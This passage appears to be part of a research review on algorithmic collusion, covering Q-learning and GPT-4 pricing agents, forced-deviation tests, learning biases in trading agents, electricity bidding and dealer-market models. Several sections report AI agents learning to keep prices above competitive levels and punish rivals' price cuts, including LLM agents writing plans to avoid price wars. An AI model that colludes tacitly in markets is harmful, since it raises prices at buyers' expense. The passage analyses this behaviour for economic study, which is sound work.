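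*Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, by the same team as the original study, reaffirms that programs of this kind learn genuinely collusive strategies when they explore at random. Lambin calls the apparent punishment schemes spurious and attributes the high prices to the programs learning at the same time. Evidence from frozen programs indicates that retaliation exists and usually makes a simple price cut unprofitable, but that the trained pairs fall well short of an equilibrium in which no deviation is profitable. A firm that used such a program would be vulnerable to a rival that installed a better one.

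### Language models that write about price wars

A language model can write down its plans for a researcher to read, although it has no table of prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the standard market. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits. It also wrote plans and insights, which it received in the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

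Fish and colleagues ran 42 markets for 300 periods each. Half of the markets used instructions that stressed profit again, and the other half used instructions that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended up above the Nash level with both, but the instructions that stressed profit led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. They report that their results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

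To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239, about one in 370, that contained "price war" or "pricing war". By a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, 221 of these were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 percent of those 221 came from the markets with higher prices. This is only a correlation, and it is based on phrases that rarely appeared in the plans.

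Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether the text affects prices. They reset a market to an earlier period, erased an agent's insights and replaced its plan with a sentence, taken from another run, about avoiding price wars. They did this with three such sentences, for both agents in all 42 markets and at 12 early periods, about 3,000 times in total. The agents then charged substantially higher prices than they had originally. Text that favoured undercutting lowered prices, so the increase was not just a side effect of replacing the plan.

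This is good evidence that an agent's written plan influences its price, but weaker evidence that expecting retaliation does, because the implanted sentences also included pricing advice. One of them was to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor", and an agent that followed this advice would charge more whether or not it expected a price war. Sentences that described the risk without giving pricing advice would separate the two explanations better.

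A worry about price wars is also a belief about the other seller, and it could be wrong. To see how the agents actually responded to each other, Fish and colleagues estimated an equation that Garra later used as well:

$$p_{i,t} = a_i + \gamma\, p_{i,t-1} + \lambda\, p_{j,t-1} + \text{error}.$$

$p_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s price in period $t$, $p_{j,t-1}$ is its rival's previous price, and $a_i$ adjusts for each agent's usual price level in a given run. A positive $\lambda$ means an agent tends to lower its price after its rival does, and a positive $\gamma$ means the change fades gradually. Both coefficients were positive, and the pattern was stronger in the markets with higher prices.

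Fish and colleagues correctly call this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, but it is also consistent with competition. In this market, a firm that maximizes only its current profit will cut its price by about 0.04 when its rival cuts by 0.10. The equation also describes ordinary price movements that occurred without a forced deviation.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, is more cautious about written plans, treating them as descriptions rather than evidence of a mechanism, because a model's stated reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer. Lee put inexpensive models from four companies into a four-seller version of the market. When all four sellers were Gemini models, they captured 72 percent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to lead prices upward, while its rivals priced a few cents below it and earned more.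 Once these mixed markets had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

High prices can evidently survive among language models even when the price leader rarely retaliates. A model in such a market could write about the danger of a price war even though its rival would be unlikely to start one. A more direct test would reset the market, as Fish and colleagues did, force one model to undercut, and compare how the other responds with its written plan intact and with it erased.

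## Forcing a deviation when rivals are hidden

Almost all of the programs in these tests could see their rivals' past prices. When programs cannot see them, a researcher can still force one program to deviate, but the others can detect this only through a signal, such as a market price, which other factors may also affect. If they do not react, they may have no rule for punishing deviations, or they may have one but have missed the deviation. To tell which, the researcher needs to know how much the signal reveals about the rival.

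### Price wars after deviations and after bad luck

Calzolari and colleagues ran the test in a market modelled on Green and Porter's. Two Q-learning programs each choose a firm's output, from 70 to 105 units in steps of 2.5. The price is a demand level minus total output, and the demand level is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Production costs nothing. Each firm produces 100 units and earns 10,000 on average in the one-period Nash equilibrium, compared with 75 units and 11,250 at the joint-profit maximum.

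Each program observes only the previous period's price, so it can confuse low demand with a rival's extra output. The price is 130 when demand is low and both firms produce 80, and also when demand is high and one firm produces 100 instead of 80.

Over 1,000 sessions, the programs reached an average profit gain of about 76 percent, which is consistent with each producing roughly 87 units. Calzolari and colleagues then made one program increase its output for one period. The other program responded by producing more, and both gradually returned to their earlier output. The response was stronger when demand was low, because the price then fell further than low demand alone could explain.

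A bad demand shock sets off the same kind of price war as a deviation. The programs react only to the price, so they respond identically when the two produce the same price, as Green and Porter's theory requires.

Their firms end a price war after a fixed number of periods, which a program that stores only one past price cannot do. If it produced more whenever the price was below some threshold, its own extra output would keep the price low and the war would never end. The learned rules avoid this because, on average, output rises smoothly as the previous price falls. After the first round of retaliation the price recovers a little, so the next round is milder, and the war gradually ends.

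This response is easier to distinguish from ordinary competition here than in a market where firms set prices, because there even a short-sighted firm follows a rival's price cut. In this market, a short-sighted firm that expects its rival to produce one more unit should produce half a unit less, but the programs learned to produce more after a low price. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the programs had been producing less than their short-term best output, and a program that merely switched to that output would also produce more.

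The retaliation could easily be strong enough to deter deviations. If both firms produce 87.5, a firm that produces 105 for one period gains about 350. A single period in which both produce 100 would then cost it about 940. But Calzolari and colleagues do not report the deviator's total profit, so their evidence for retaliation is stronger than their evidence for deterrence. They also held demand constant during the test, which made the responses easier to see but removed the shocks that normally help hide a deviation.

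To measure how much hidden output hurts the firms, they compared profit gains across several versions of the market:

| What each program sees | Constant demand | Two demand levels | Five demand levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Only the last price | 90% | 76% | 72% |

With constant demand, programs that saw only the price did slightly better than those that saw both outputs, perhaps because they had a smaller table to learn. Random demand reduced the profit gain by about 13 points for programs that saw only the price and by about 4 points for those that saw outputs. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the 9-point difference to imperfect monitoring. With five demand levels, from 250 to 350, the same calculation gives a difference of about 18 points.

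The last case raises doubt about what keeps profits high. The average rule is almost flat at high prices and slopes only slightly at low ones, so the programs barely retaliate, yet they still achieve a profit gain of 72 percent. Forcing a deviation in this version of the market would help show whether such weak retaliation deters deviations.

### Two agents selling the same shares

Competitors can also hurt each other by trading too fast. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, Lillo and Macrì (2026) gave two agents 100 shares each and ten steps to sell them. The price starts at $10, and each share either agent sells lowers it by $0.001 in later steps. The price an agent gets in a step is also reduced by $0.002 for each share it sells in that step. An agent's cost is the starting value of its shares minus the cash it raises.

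A two-step version shows the conflict. If both agents sell 50 shares in each step, each has a cost of $15.00. If one sells 60 first and 40 later while the other keeps to 50 and 50, the faster seller's cost falls to $14.80 and the slower one's rises to $15.50. If both sell 60 first, each has a cost of $15.20 and neither can lower it by changing only its own schedule. Selling early is therefore the competitive outcome, although selling evenly minimises the joint cost.

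Lillo and Macrì used a form of Q-learning to train 20 pairs of neural-network agents at each of three noise levels. Each agent saw the current step, its own remaining shares and the last market price, but not the other agent's trades.

At the lowest noise level, both agents in most pairs ended up with average costs between the Nash level and the joint minimum. At the two higher levels, this happened in only about half of the pairs. In most of the other pairs, one agent sold quickly and had a cost below the Nash level, while the other sold slowly and had a cost above it. Agents that trained at one noise level and then traded at another mostly kept their low costs.

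Lillo and Macrì define collusion as any pair of schedules with the lowest possible joint cost. This definition is looser than Harrington's and does not involve punishment, and they decline to conclude that their agents collude in his sense. Costs below the Nash level show that the agents benefit from each other's restraint, but not that either would punish the other for abandoning it.

They considered whether the fast selling in some pairs might be punishment for an earlier deviation but could not tell. Each sale ends after ten steps and the next starts afresh, so they could not follow a deviation through a long price war and back to cooperation. They leave a forced-deviation test like that of Calvano and colleagues to later work. Their caution seems right, since the two agents in a pair could also have learned to sell at different speeds during training without either reacting to the other.

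### How well the price hides the rival

In this market, an agent can estimate what its rival sold in a step from the change in price:

$$\text{rival's sales} \approx \frac{\text{fall in price}}{0.001} - \text{own sales}.$$

If the price falls by $0.018 in a step in which an agent sold 10 shares, its rival sold about 8. Random shocks also move the price, so the estimate is less accurate when shocks are larger. The volatility is the size of a typical shock in one step, and Lillo and Macrì set it at $10^{-9}$, $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-2}$ dollars. The table compares a typical shock with the price change from selling one share and from selling ten, the number an agent sells per step if it sells evenly.

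| Volatility | Effect of one extra share, relative to noise | Effect of ten shares, relative to noise | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | a millionth of a share |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1 | 10 | 1 share |
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 shares |

At the lowest volatility, an agent could effectively work out its rival's trade one step later from the information it has, though it would have to learn how from experience. Results from this setting therefore provide little evidence about punishment between sellers who cannot observe each other, and they belong with the experiments in which rivals' prices were visible.

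Lillo and Macrì's agents see only the last price, but they can work out the rival's total sales from it. After five steps at the lowest volatility, an agent with 50 shares left can infer from a price of $9.90 that its rival has also sold 50. Random shocks add up over time, so the typical error in this estimate after five steps is about 2 shares at the middle volatility and about 22 at the highest. At the middle volatility, an agent can still detect a rival that sells much too fast, but at the highest such a rival is well hidden.

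At the highest setting, about half of the pairs still had costs below the Nash level. Precise retaliation is unlikely to explain this, because an agent could not tell whether its rival had sold 30 shares or 50.

### A forced first trade

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* reports the experiment that Lillo and Macrì left for later, in nearly the same market. The agents also remember the prices and their own trades from earlier in the sale, and their combined orders determine the price each receives. The researchers trained ten pairs, all at the lowest volatility. In every pair, both agents' costs were between the joint minimum and the Nash level.

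To find a profitable deviation, the researchers averaged the learned selling schedules and trained a new agent against an opponent that followed this average without reacting. The new agent found a cheaper schedule. The researchers then took the original pairs, switched off learning, and forced one agent to make the first trade of that schedule. From the second step on, the forced agent followed its own learned rule.

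The other agent sold more in steps 2 to 5 and less later, which lowered the price while the deviator still had shares to sell. To measure the effect, the researchers compared the deviator's cost in three cases: without the deviation ($C_B$), with the deviation if the other agent kept to its usual schedule ($C_0$), and with the deviation if the other agent reacted ($C_R$). The gain from deviating is $C_B - C_0$ and the loss from punishment is $C_R - C_0$.

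The loss exceeded the gain in all 10,000 paired cases, but these amount to only about 20 different tests. They come from ten pairs of agents, with two choices of deviator per pair and 500 sales for each choice. Those 500 sales are nearly identical because there was almost no noise and no random exploration. Still, the result held in all ten separately trained pairs whichever agent deviated, which would be very unlikely by chance.

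The reaction is also tiny. The other agent changed its sales by less than about a tenth of a share in any step, while a typical trade is about ten shares. That could cost the deviator at most a few cents on a sale worth about $1,000. The deviator gained even less from the forced trade, so the test involves a weak temptation to deviate and a correspondingly weak punishment.

When the other agent reacted, its average cost was about the same as if it had kept to its usual schedule. The researchers also sampled thousands of similar schedules and found some that would have lowered its cost while hurting the deviator less. By Dorner's standard, the agent therefore chose a costly punishment, which is some of the better evidence that its response was more than ordinary competition. But a rational opponent would not find the threat credible, because a milder response would have cost the agent less.

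Backward induction strengthens that objection. Both agents must sell whatever they have left in the tenth step, after which neither can be punished. In the study's Nash benchmark, each agent can already react to what it has seen earlier in the sale. Unless the game has another equilibrium, rational agents could not use threats to push their costs below that benchmark. The learned punishment can still affect agents that learn by trial and error, because they respond to losses they have experienced.

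In the training records, first trades close to the tested deviation became more common until about episode 18,000 of 40,000 and then declined, as did cases in which the other agent responded by selling more. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with agents learning that deviations are unprofitable. But the agents also explored less and less during the first three-quarters of training, so unusual first trades would have become rarer even without punishment.

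The test covers only one deviation, in the first step. The rest of the tempting schedule was never tried against an agent that could react, nor was a deviation that began later, when fewer steps remain for retaliation. In the audit of programs that saw each other's prices, a single price cut usually lost money even though a longer plan would have been profitable. Training a new agent against an opponent that no longer learns but still reacts would show whether the same is true here.

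A test with more noise would also need to hide from each agent the price at which it trades. Random shocks in this market arrive after each trade, so this price depends only on the previous market price and the two agents' orders. An agent that knew it could work out its rival's order exactly, at any volatility. The agents do not get this price as an input, but a real trader would know it.

### Traders whose retaliation disappears in noise

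Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, also varied the noise, and they forced deviations in both quiet and noisy markets. In each period of their simulation, two Q-learning traders observe the future value of a short-lived asset and choose how much of it to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. Large orders move the price against both Q-learning traders, so they earn most if both hold back, but each can gain by trading more heavily than the other. Each trader observes the last period's price and asset value but not its rival's order.

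In the main experiments, a typical order is roughly 100 units. Random orders are about 0.1 units in the low-noise market and about 100 units in the high-noise market. The price therefore almost reveals the rival's order in the low-noise market and mostly conceals it in the high-noise market.

In the low-noise market, traders captured about 75 percent of the extra profit available to a cartel. When Dou and colleagues forced one trader to trade more heavily for a period, both traded heavily in the next period and lost money. An unexpected random order had the same effect if it moved the price far enough. An order equal to 0.25 percent of a typical trader's order produced no reaction on average, while orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent produced reactions of similar size. This pattern is close to Green and Porter's trigger price, which also punishes traders who have not deviated.

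They then trained traders that could not see the last price, and the extra profit disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the forced deviation alone, because it connects the reaction to the high profits.

In the high-noise market, the trader that deviated made a profit, its rival did not react, and both went back to their usual orders. Yet both traders still earned well above the Nash level. Dou and colleagues attribute these high profits to a shared learning bias against heavy trading.

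A small example shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose that a large order earns 3 or loses 1 with equal probability, for an average of 1, while a small order always earns 0.8. A Q-learning trader initially values the large order at 1 and gives each new result a weight of one half. If the large order loses, its value falls to 0, so the trader switches to small orders and seldom tries a large one again. If it wins, its value rises to 2, and the trader keeps placing large orders until losses bring the value below 0.8. The trader therefore collects less of the evidence that would correct its estimate after bad luck than after good luck.

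The simulated traders give each new result a weight of only 1 percent, but their losses in a noisy market can be very large, so both become too cautious. Each profits from the other's caution. A trader that does not react to a deviation may therefore have no punishment to carry out, and has not necessarily missed the signal.

More noise should reduce profits if retaliation is keeping them high, because deviations become harder to detect, but should increase profits if the learning bias is responsible. In the simulations, average profits first fell and then rose as noise increased. Making traders more patient also raised profits in the low-noise market but had little effect in the high-noise one. These patterns independently support the results of the forced deviations.

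Retaliation required both low noise and a large group of investors who trade without regard to news about the asset. When Dou and colleagues made this group small, the informed traders ignored forced deviations at both noise levels and still earned more than the Nash profit. With few such investors, the market maker tries harder to work out the asset's value from the orders. Informed traders must then trade cautiously to avoid revealing that value, and they can infer little from the price about one another's trades.

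Dou and colleagues call both kinds of outcome collusion. They require only that traders earn more than the Nash profit and that a trader could gain for one period by deviating at the others' expense. Only the traders that retaliate could be colluding in Harrington's sense. Even for them, the numerical checks showed only that small deviations were unprofitable, so a more elaborate plan might still be profitable.

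The cautious traders seem more vulnerable to a better algorithm, since nobody would punish a competitor that learned to trade heavily. All the traders in the main experiments used the same algorithm and settings. Dou and colleagues describe this uniformity as helpful for producing either outcome, but not necessary. In an extension where traders could choose how carefully to learn, they sometimes all settled on cruder learning, although any one of them would have earned more by switching to a better method alone.

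### Electricity bids after the punishment is gone

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* reports a case where high prices did not depend on the agents' ability to retaliate. Four generating companies bid to supply a small network. After each round, each company sees its own output, its own profit and the electricity price at every point in the network, but not the other companies' bids.

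Companies can infer more about their rivals here than hidden bids would suggest. Demand, costs and the network stay the same from round to round, so once bids have settled, any change in prices must come from a change in someone's bid. A company may be unable to tell who changed their bid, but it can rule out a chance change in demand or costs. Each program chose its bids using only its own records, but during training, the part that evaluates those bids could also use information about the whole market.

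The researchers trained agents in 18 markets that differed in demand, how much the companies' costs varied and whether transmission lines had binding limits. Mark-ups over marginal-cost bidding were modest without binding line limits and much higher with them. These limits can leave a company with few competitors able to reach its customers, so some of the mark-up would exist without coordination. A comparison with marginal cost cannot separate this market power from collusion.

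They closely examined three markets with line limits, chosen because prices were fairly stable, bids were not stuck at the maximum, and at least one company could gain by deviating. The results for these three do not show how common punishment was among all 18 markets.

In each market, they made one company choose its most profitable bid for the current round, over and over, while the others kept to their learned behaviour:

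- With low demand and large cost differences, the other three companies temporarily lowered their bids, which reduced the deviator's profit, and then returned to their earlier bids.
- With low demand and medium cost differences, two companies reacted strongly and the third hardly changed its bid. The deviator's profit still fell, so the third company may have been leaving the work of punishing to the others.
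- With medium demand and large cost differences, the others showed no clear reaction and the deviator kept its gain, although prices in this market were also high.

Another test started from the learned bids and let the companies take turns choosing their most profitable response. In the two low-demand markets, deviating was profitable at first, but profits then generally fell below what the learned bids had earned. This suggests that those agents earned more than short-sighted competitors would have, which the comparison with marginal cost could not show. The medium-demand market did not fit this pattern, and the researchers attribute its high prices to the network.

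They also retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no concern for future profits. They expected this to make bids more competitive, but bids did not fall systematically, and the changes varied by company and market. When they forced a deviation again, the agents in the two low-demand markets no longer retaliated.

The study counts this as support for tacit collusion in both markets because the punishment disappeared. That seems too generous, since agents with almost no memory can hardly respond to a past deviation. The punishment would have disappeared whether or not it had been keeping prices high. Under the criterion, prices and profits should have fallen, but there is little sign of either in the bids.

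The result differs from the one in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market, where traders that could not see the last price lost all their extra profit. In the electricity markets, companies retaliated when they could but bid about as high when they could not, so retaliation may have contributed little to the high prices.

However, the retrained agents could have learned to bid high in a different way, so the experiment does not prove that retaliation had no effect on the original agents. The experiment also changed memory and patience together. Agents with a full memory but no concern for the future could still react to a deviation, but they would have no reason to give up current profit to punish it. Training such agents would show whether the original agents lowered their bids to invest in later cooperation or because a lower bid was the best response.

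## Algorithmic cooperation: high prices without punishment

Han calls the high profits of his memoryless dealer programs "cooperation" rather than collusion. The term algorithmic cooperation covers any supra-competitive outcome that learning agents reach, whatever mechanism sustains it.

Han's motivating example is a 1994 finding by Christie and Schultz that Nasdaq dealers avoided quotes in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. Newspapers reported the finding in late May, and several dealers suddenly began to quote odd eighths more often. Brokerage firms later agreed to pay about $900 million to settle a civil suit, without admitting wrongdoing. Han also mentions a press report that dealers who broke the usual spreads were openly harassed. If that report was right, the human dealers could punish each other, which programs without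 memory could not do.

### When the high quote is already an equilibrium

In Han's market with quotes of 0.1 and 0.8, the two dealers earn:

| | B quotes 0.1 | B quotes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A quotes 0.1** | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.1, 0 |
| **A quotes 0.8** | 0, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Game theorists call a market like this, with a low and a high equilibrium, a stag hunt. A dealer expects to do better by quoting 0.8 whenever it thinks the chance that its rival quotes 0.8 is above one in seven. The temperature controls how randomly the dealers choose. At a temperature of 0.1, the trained dealers quoted 0.8 about 94 percent of the time. At 0.01, the starting point mattered more. Dealers that began with no preference always ended at 0.8, while dealers with a slight initial preference for 0.1 and a learning rate that shrank faster quoted 0.1 about 99 percent of the time.

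Whether 0.8 is supra-competitive depends on which equilibrium is the benchmark. Han counts it as cooperation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) treats every price up to the highest one in any Nash equilibrium as competitive, which would include 0.8. That convention seems better here because neither dealer gives up any profit by quoting 0.8. Investors still pay eight times as much as in the other equilibrium, but that is because the menu of quotes is short. A dealer that could quote 0.7 would take the whole order and earn 0.7 instead of 0.4, so adding any quote between 0.4 and 0.8 eliminates the high equilibrium.

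The prisoner's dilemma with quotes of 0.41 and 0.8 is therefore a better test. At a temperature of 0.01, dealers that started with no preference ended at the low quote in 8 of 10 runs. When Han set the high quote's starting value 0.02 above the low quote's in the dealers' tables, 8 of 10 runs ended at the high quote. The incentives were the same, so the difference came from the starting values.

Han then let the dealers choose among ten spreads, from 0.1 to 1.0, in a market where the only equilibrium is for both to quote 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, they quoted 0.3 most often, about 17 percent of the time, and 0.1 only 9 percent of the time. Their choices were still quite random at that temperature because no quote was worth more than 0.142 to them. Against a rival that often quotes high by chance, 0.3 is the most profitable quote, earning that 0.142 on average, compared with 0.078 for a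 quote of 0.1. In a related market with inventory costs, lowering the temperature to 0.01 raised the probability of the lowest quotes from 8 percent to 99.6 percent. Much of this cooperation therefore comes from dealers continuing to explore at random.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.01, Han's dealers with memory earned about 0.112 per period, compared with 0.093 for dealers without it. The dealers with memory could have punished each other, but Han did not force a deviation to test whether they would.

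His claim that adding dealers does not reliably prevent cooperation needs qualifying. He proves that, even with infinitely many dealers, each may keep using spreads above the lowest one, but investors trade at the best quote. If 50 dealers each picked one of ten spreads at random, at least one would quote the lowest spread 99.5 percent of the time. In a 2022 version of their dealer experiment, Colliard and colleagues found that the mark-up shrank as they added dealers, though it came close to zero only with ten.

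### Spreads above Nash in a continuous market

Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, study a more realistic setting in which clients request quotes at random moments and each dealer's quotes depend on its own inventory. They model competition as a Nash equilibrium and collusion as a Pareto optimum, a set of quotes at which no dealer can gain unless another loses. Neural-network programs that shared no information learned to quote spreads above the Nash level.

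Cont and Xiong call this tacit collusion, but their definition involves no threat, so "algorithmic cooperation" describes it better. Pareto optimality is also a weaker condition than joint-profit maximization, since it can hold even when one dealer earns nearly all the profit.

The dealers in Colliard and colleagues' Nash benchmark know how orders arrive, while the pricing programs have to learn it. Some of the gap between the programs' quotes and the benchmark could therefore come from errors that a program would make even without a competitor. To check for this, Colliard and colleagues trained a dealer alone. Its average quote was below the monopoly price, while two competing dealers quoted above the competitive price. Learning errors in that market evidently did not simply raise every quote.

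### Prices that nobody tests

Abada and Lambin, who studied Q-learning in electricity markets, attribute seemingly collusive results to poor exploration. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that poor exploration can produce such results. Firms in their model start with a table of values all set to zero, experiment for a limited time, and then always charge the price with the highest value in the table.

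Suppose every firm happens to charge the same high price in every experimental period. The value of that price rises above zero, while the value of undercutting stays at zero because nobody has tried it. Once the experiments end, all the firms charge the high price forever and never correct the error, even though their tables could store a different response to every combination of past prices.

The proof shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is common. The lower bound on its probability is at most 1 in 16 with two firms and two prices, and about 1 in 50,000 with 15 prices. The same argument works for the competitive price, so poor exploration alone does not explain why prices end up high more often than low. The size of the profits may help explain it, because a price that earns more when all firms charge it gains value faster, which makes the firms more likely to repeat it.

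Chica and colleagues use the term "naive collusion" for a strategy of charging the high price whatever happened before. It is an equilibrium only if charging the high price is a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game, as in Han's stag hunt. They compare the error behind it to Rothschild's 1974 result that a seller with no competitors may settle on the wrong price even if it experiments optimally, because it learns about a price only by charging it.

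### Learning only from the chosen price

A dealer could learn about undercutting without trying it if it could calculate what each quote on its menu would have earned. The dealer stuck at 0.8 needed 19 trials of 0.41 to learn that undercutting is more profitable. If it picks a quote at random 1 percent of the time, it tries 0.41 about once every 200 periods, so 19 trials take around 3,800 periods. If it also updated its estimate for the quote it did not use, it would need only 19 periods.

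Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared these two ways of learning in simulated price competition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that whether high prices emerged depended on details of the algorithm such as how it learned. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) notes that the programs in Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's study settled on dominated prices, which earn less than some other price no matter what the rival charges.

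A dealer can calculate what another quote would have earned only if it knows its rival's quote or how demand responds, and it rarely knows either when quotes are hidden. Hidden quotes therefore make punishment harder to identify and also make prices more likely to stay high without it.

### Experiments that move together

Hansen, Misra and Pai studied an algorithm called upper confidence bound, or UCB. It adds a bonus to the estimated profit of any price it has rarely tried and then charges the price with the highest total, so its choices involve no randomness. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues explain that two identical copies will test the same prices at the same time and never collect data on the benefit of undercutting. In the dealer market, each copy would earn 0.205 when both quoted 0.41 and 0.4 when both quoted 0.8, so its profit estimate would be higher for the high quote.

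With linear demand, one can calculate how far this raises prices. Suppose a seller with no costs sells $a - bp + cp'$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $p'$ is its rival's. It cannot see $p'$, so it estimates demand from its own prices and sales alone. If the sellers' tests are equally large and have correlation $\rho$, the seller estimates that a price rise of 1 costs it $b - \rho c$ sales, when the true figure is $b$. Two such sellers settle at

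$$p = \frac{a}{2b - (1+\rho)c}.$$

Independent tests ($\rho = 0$) lead to the Nash price, and perfectly matched tests ($\rho = 1$) lead to the monopoly price. With $a = 2.5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.4$, the Nash price is 1.56, the monopoly price is 2.08, and $\rho = 0.5$ gives a price of 1.79.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) simulates two sellers with the same demand parameters whose price experiments are independent and fade over time. Some runs ended near the Nash price, some near the monopoly price and some in between. When the experiments did not fade, prices converged to the Nash price, though the sellers kept losing revenue to experimentation. The paper also shows that a seller that includes its rivals' prices in its demand model earns more than one that ignores them. It concludes that ignoring rivals does not reliably lead to high prices, but sellers that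 cannot see their rivals' prices have no alternative.

The matched tests of UCB programs are easily disrupted. Hansen and colleagues found them only when profits contained little noise, because noise gives the two copies different data. In further simulations, reported in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner found that prices stayed high only when every seller used the same UCB algorithm, and that this effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly fell to the Nash level.

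### Price wars that restore high prices

Programs that experiment at random can also become linked, a process Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. Suppose two dealers have both been quoting 0.8, and dealer A's experiments have just raised its estimate of the value of quoting 0.41 slightly above its estimate for 0.8. Each dealer gives new results a weight of 0.15, ignores future profits and does not experiment during the next six periods.

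| Period | A quotes | B quotes | A's values for 0.41 and 0.8 afterwards | B's values for 0.41 and 0.8 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.401, 0.400 | 0.390, 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.402, 0.400 | 0.390, 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.373, 0.400 | 0.362, 0.340 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.373, 0.340 | 0.369, 0.340 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.348, 0.340 | 0.345, 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.326, 0.340 | 0.324, 0.340 |
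| 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.326, 0.349 | 0.324, 0.349 |

Dealer A undercuts, and dealer B switches to the low quote, 0.41, because 0.8 no longer earns anything. While both quote 0.41, the value they assign to it falls quickly. A dealer updates the value of 0.8 only when it quotes 0.8, so that value still mostly reflects the time when both quoted high. By the sixth period, both dealers again assign a higher value to 0.8 than to 0.41.

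The quotes show an undercut, a short price war and a recovery. Over the first five periods A earns 1.025, compared with the 2 it would have earned if both dealers had kept quoting 0.8. B, however, has only been revising its values.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this process can produce endless cycles in a prisoner's dilemma, with both programs cooperating most of the time. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that the result holds for moderate rates of exploration. The cycles also require a program to revise the values of rarely used actions more slowly. If the dealers updated the values of both quotes in every period, the value of 0.8 would keep falling during the price war and the dealers would stay at 0.41. Banchio and Mantegazza also prove that programs that revise all their values at the same speed learn to avoid dominated actions.

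### A fixed strategy against a learning seller

In the examples so far, at least one program could earn more by undercutting and fails to learn this. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that high prices can last even if neither seller makes this mistake. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have. The other draws its price each round from the same fixed distribution, so it never reacts to anything.

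Suppose that buyers always choose the cheaper seller, will pay up to 1, and cost nothing to serve. The seller with the fixed distribution chooses it so that, for any $x$ between 0.37 and 1, its price is above $x$ with probability $0.37/x$. If the learner charges $x$, it makes a sale with that probability, so it earns 0.37 on average at any price in the range. A small adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 slightly more profitable than the rest, and the learner settles there. The other seller is then cheaper about 63 percent of the time and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, although the Nash price is close to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also find 0.74 numerically, but the levels they can prove are lower.

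A learner has no swap regret if it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one price with another. If the learner meets this stricter condition, the two sellers' algorithms can form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither seller can do better by switching to any other algorithm. This contradicts the view of Calvano and colleagues that high prices without a reward-punishment scheme come from a failure to optimise.

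However, the seller with the fixed distribution has a reason to keep its prices high: if it cut them permanently, the learner would eventually cut its own. Harrington's later argument requires this kind of link between one firm's price today and another's tomorrow. Dorner would at most call the learner's reaction costless punishment, since the learner is only pursuing its own profit. The result is convincing evidence that high prices need no deliberate threat, but weaker evidence that they can last without any deterrence.

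### Learners that end near the competitive price

Some algorithms provably avoid high prices when every seller uses them. A mean-based algorithm rarely chooses a price that has performed clearly worse on average than another. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner prove that sellers using such algorithms end up at or close to the Nash price if buyers always choose the cheapest seller or if demand is linear. The proof covers algorithms that learn only from the seller's own profits, such as the widely used Exp3, so it also applies when rivals' prices are hidden.

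*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) extends this to a larger class of algorithms and to the standard market of Calvano and colleagues. A domination-avoiding algorithm only has to stop using a price if another price would have earned more in nearly every past round.

This weak requirement rules out prices in successive rounds. If nobody charges more than the monopoly price of 1.925, a price of about 1.66 always earns more than any higher price, so both sellers eventually abandon everything above 1.66. Once neither seller exceeds 1.66, they abandon prices above about 1.55 for the same reason, then those above 1.51, and then those above 1.49. A similar process eliminates prices that are too low. Nisan and Zerah prove that, in the long run, the sellers almost always charge within two menu steps of the Nash price of 1.473. Their proof does not establish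 how long this takes.

Giving such a program memory does not change the result, as long as it runs a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each remembered situation. Nisan and Zerah explain that the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues avoid this result because they take future profits into account and can therefore pass up an immediate gain. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Colliard and colleagues' dealers had no memory and still charged high prices. A program that rarely tries the better price may never learn that its usual price is worse.

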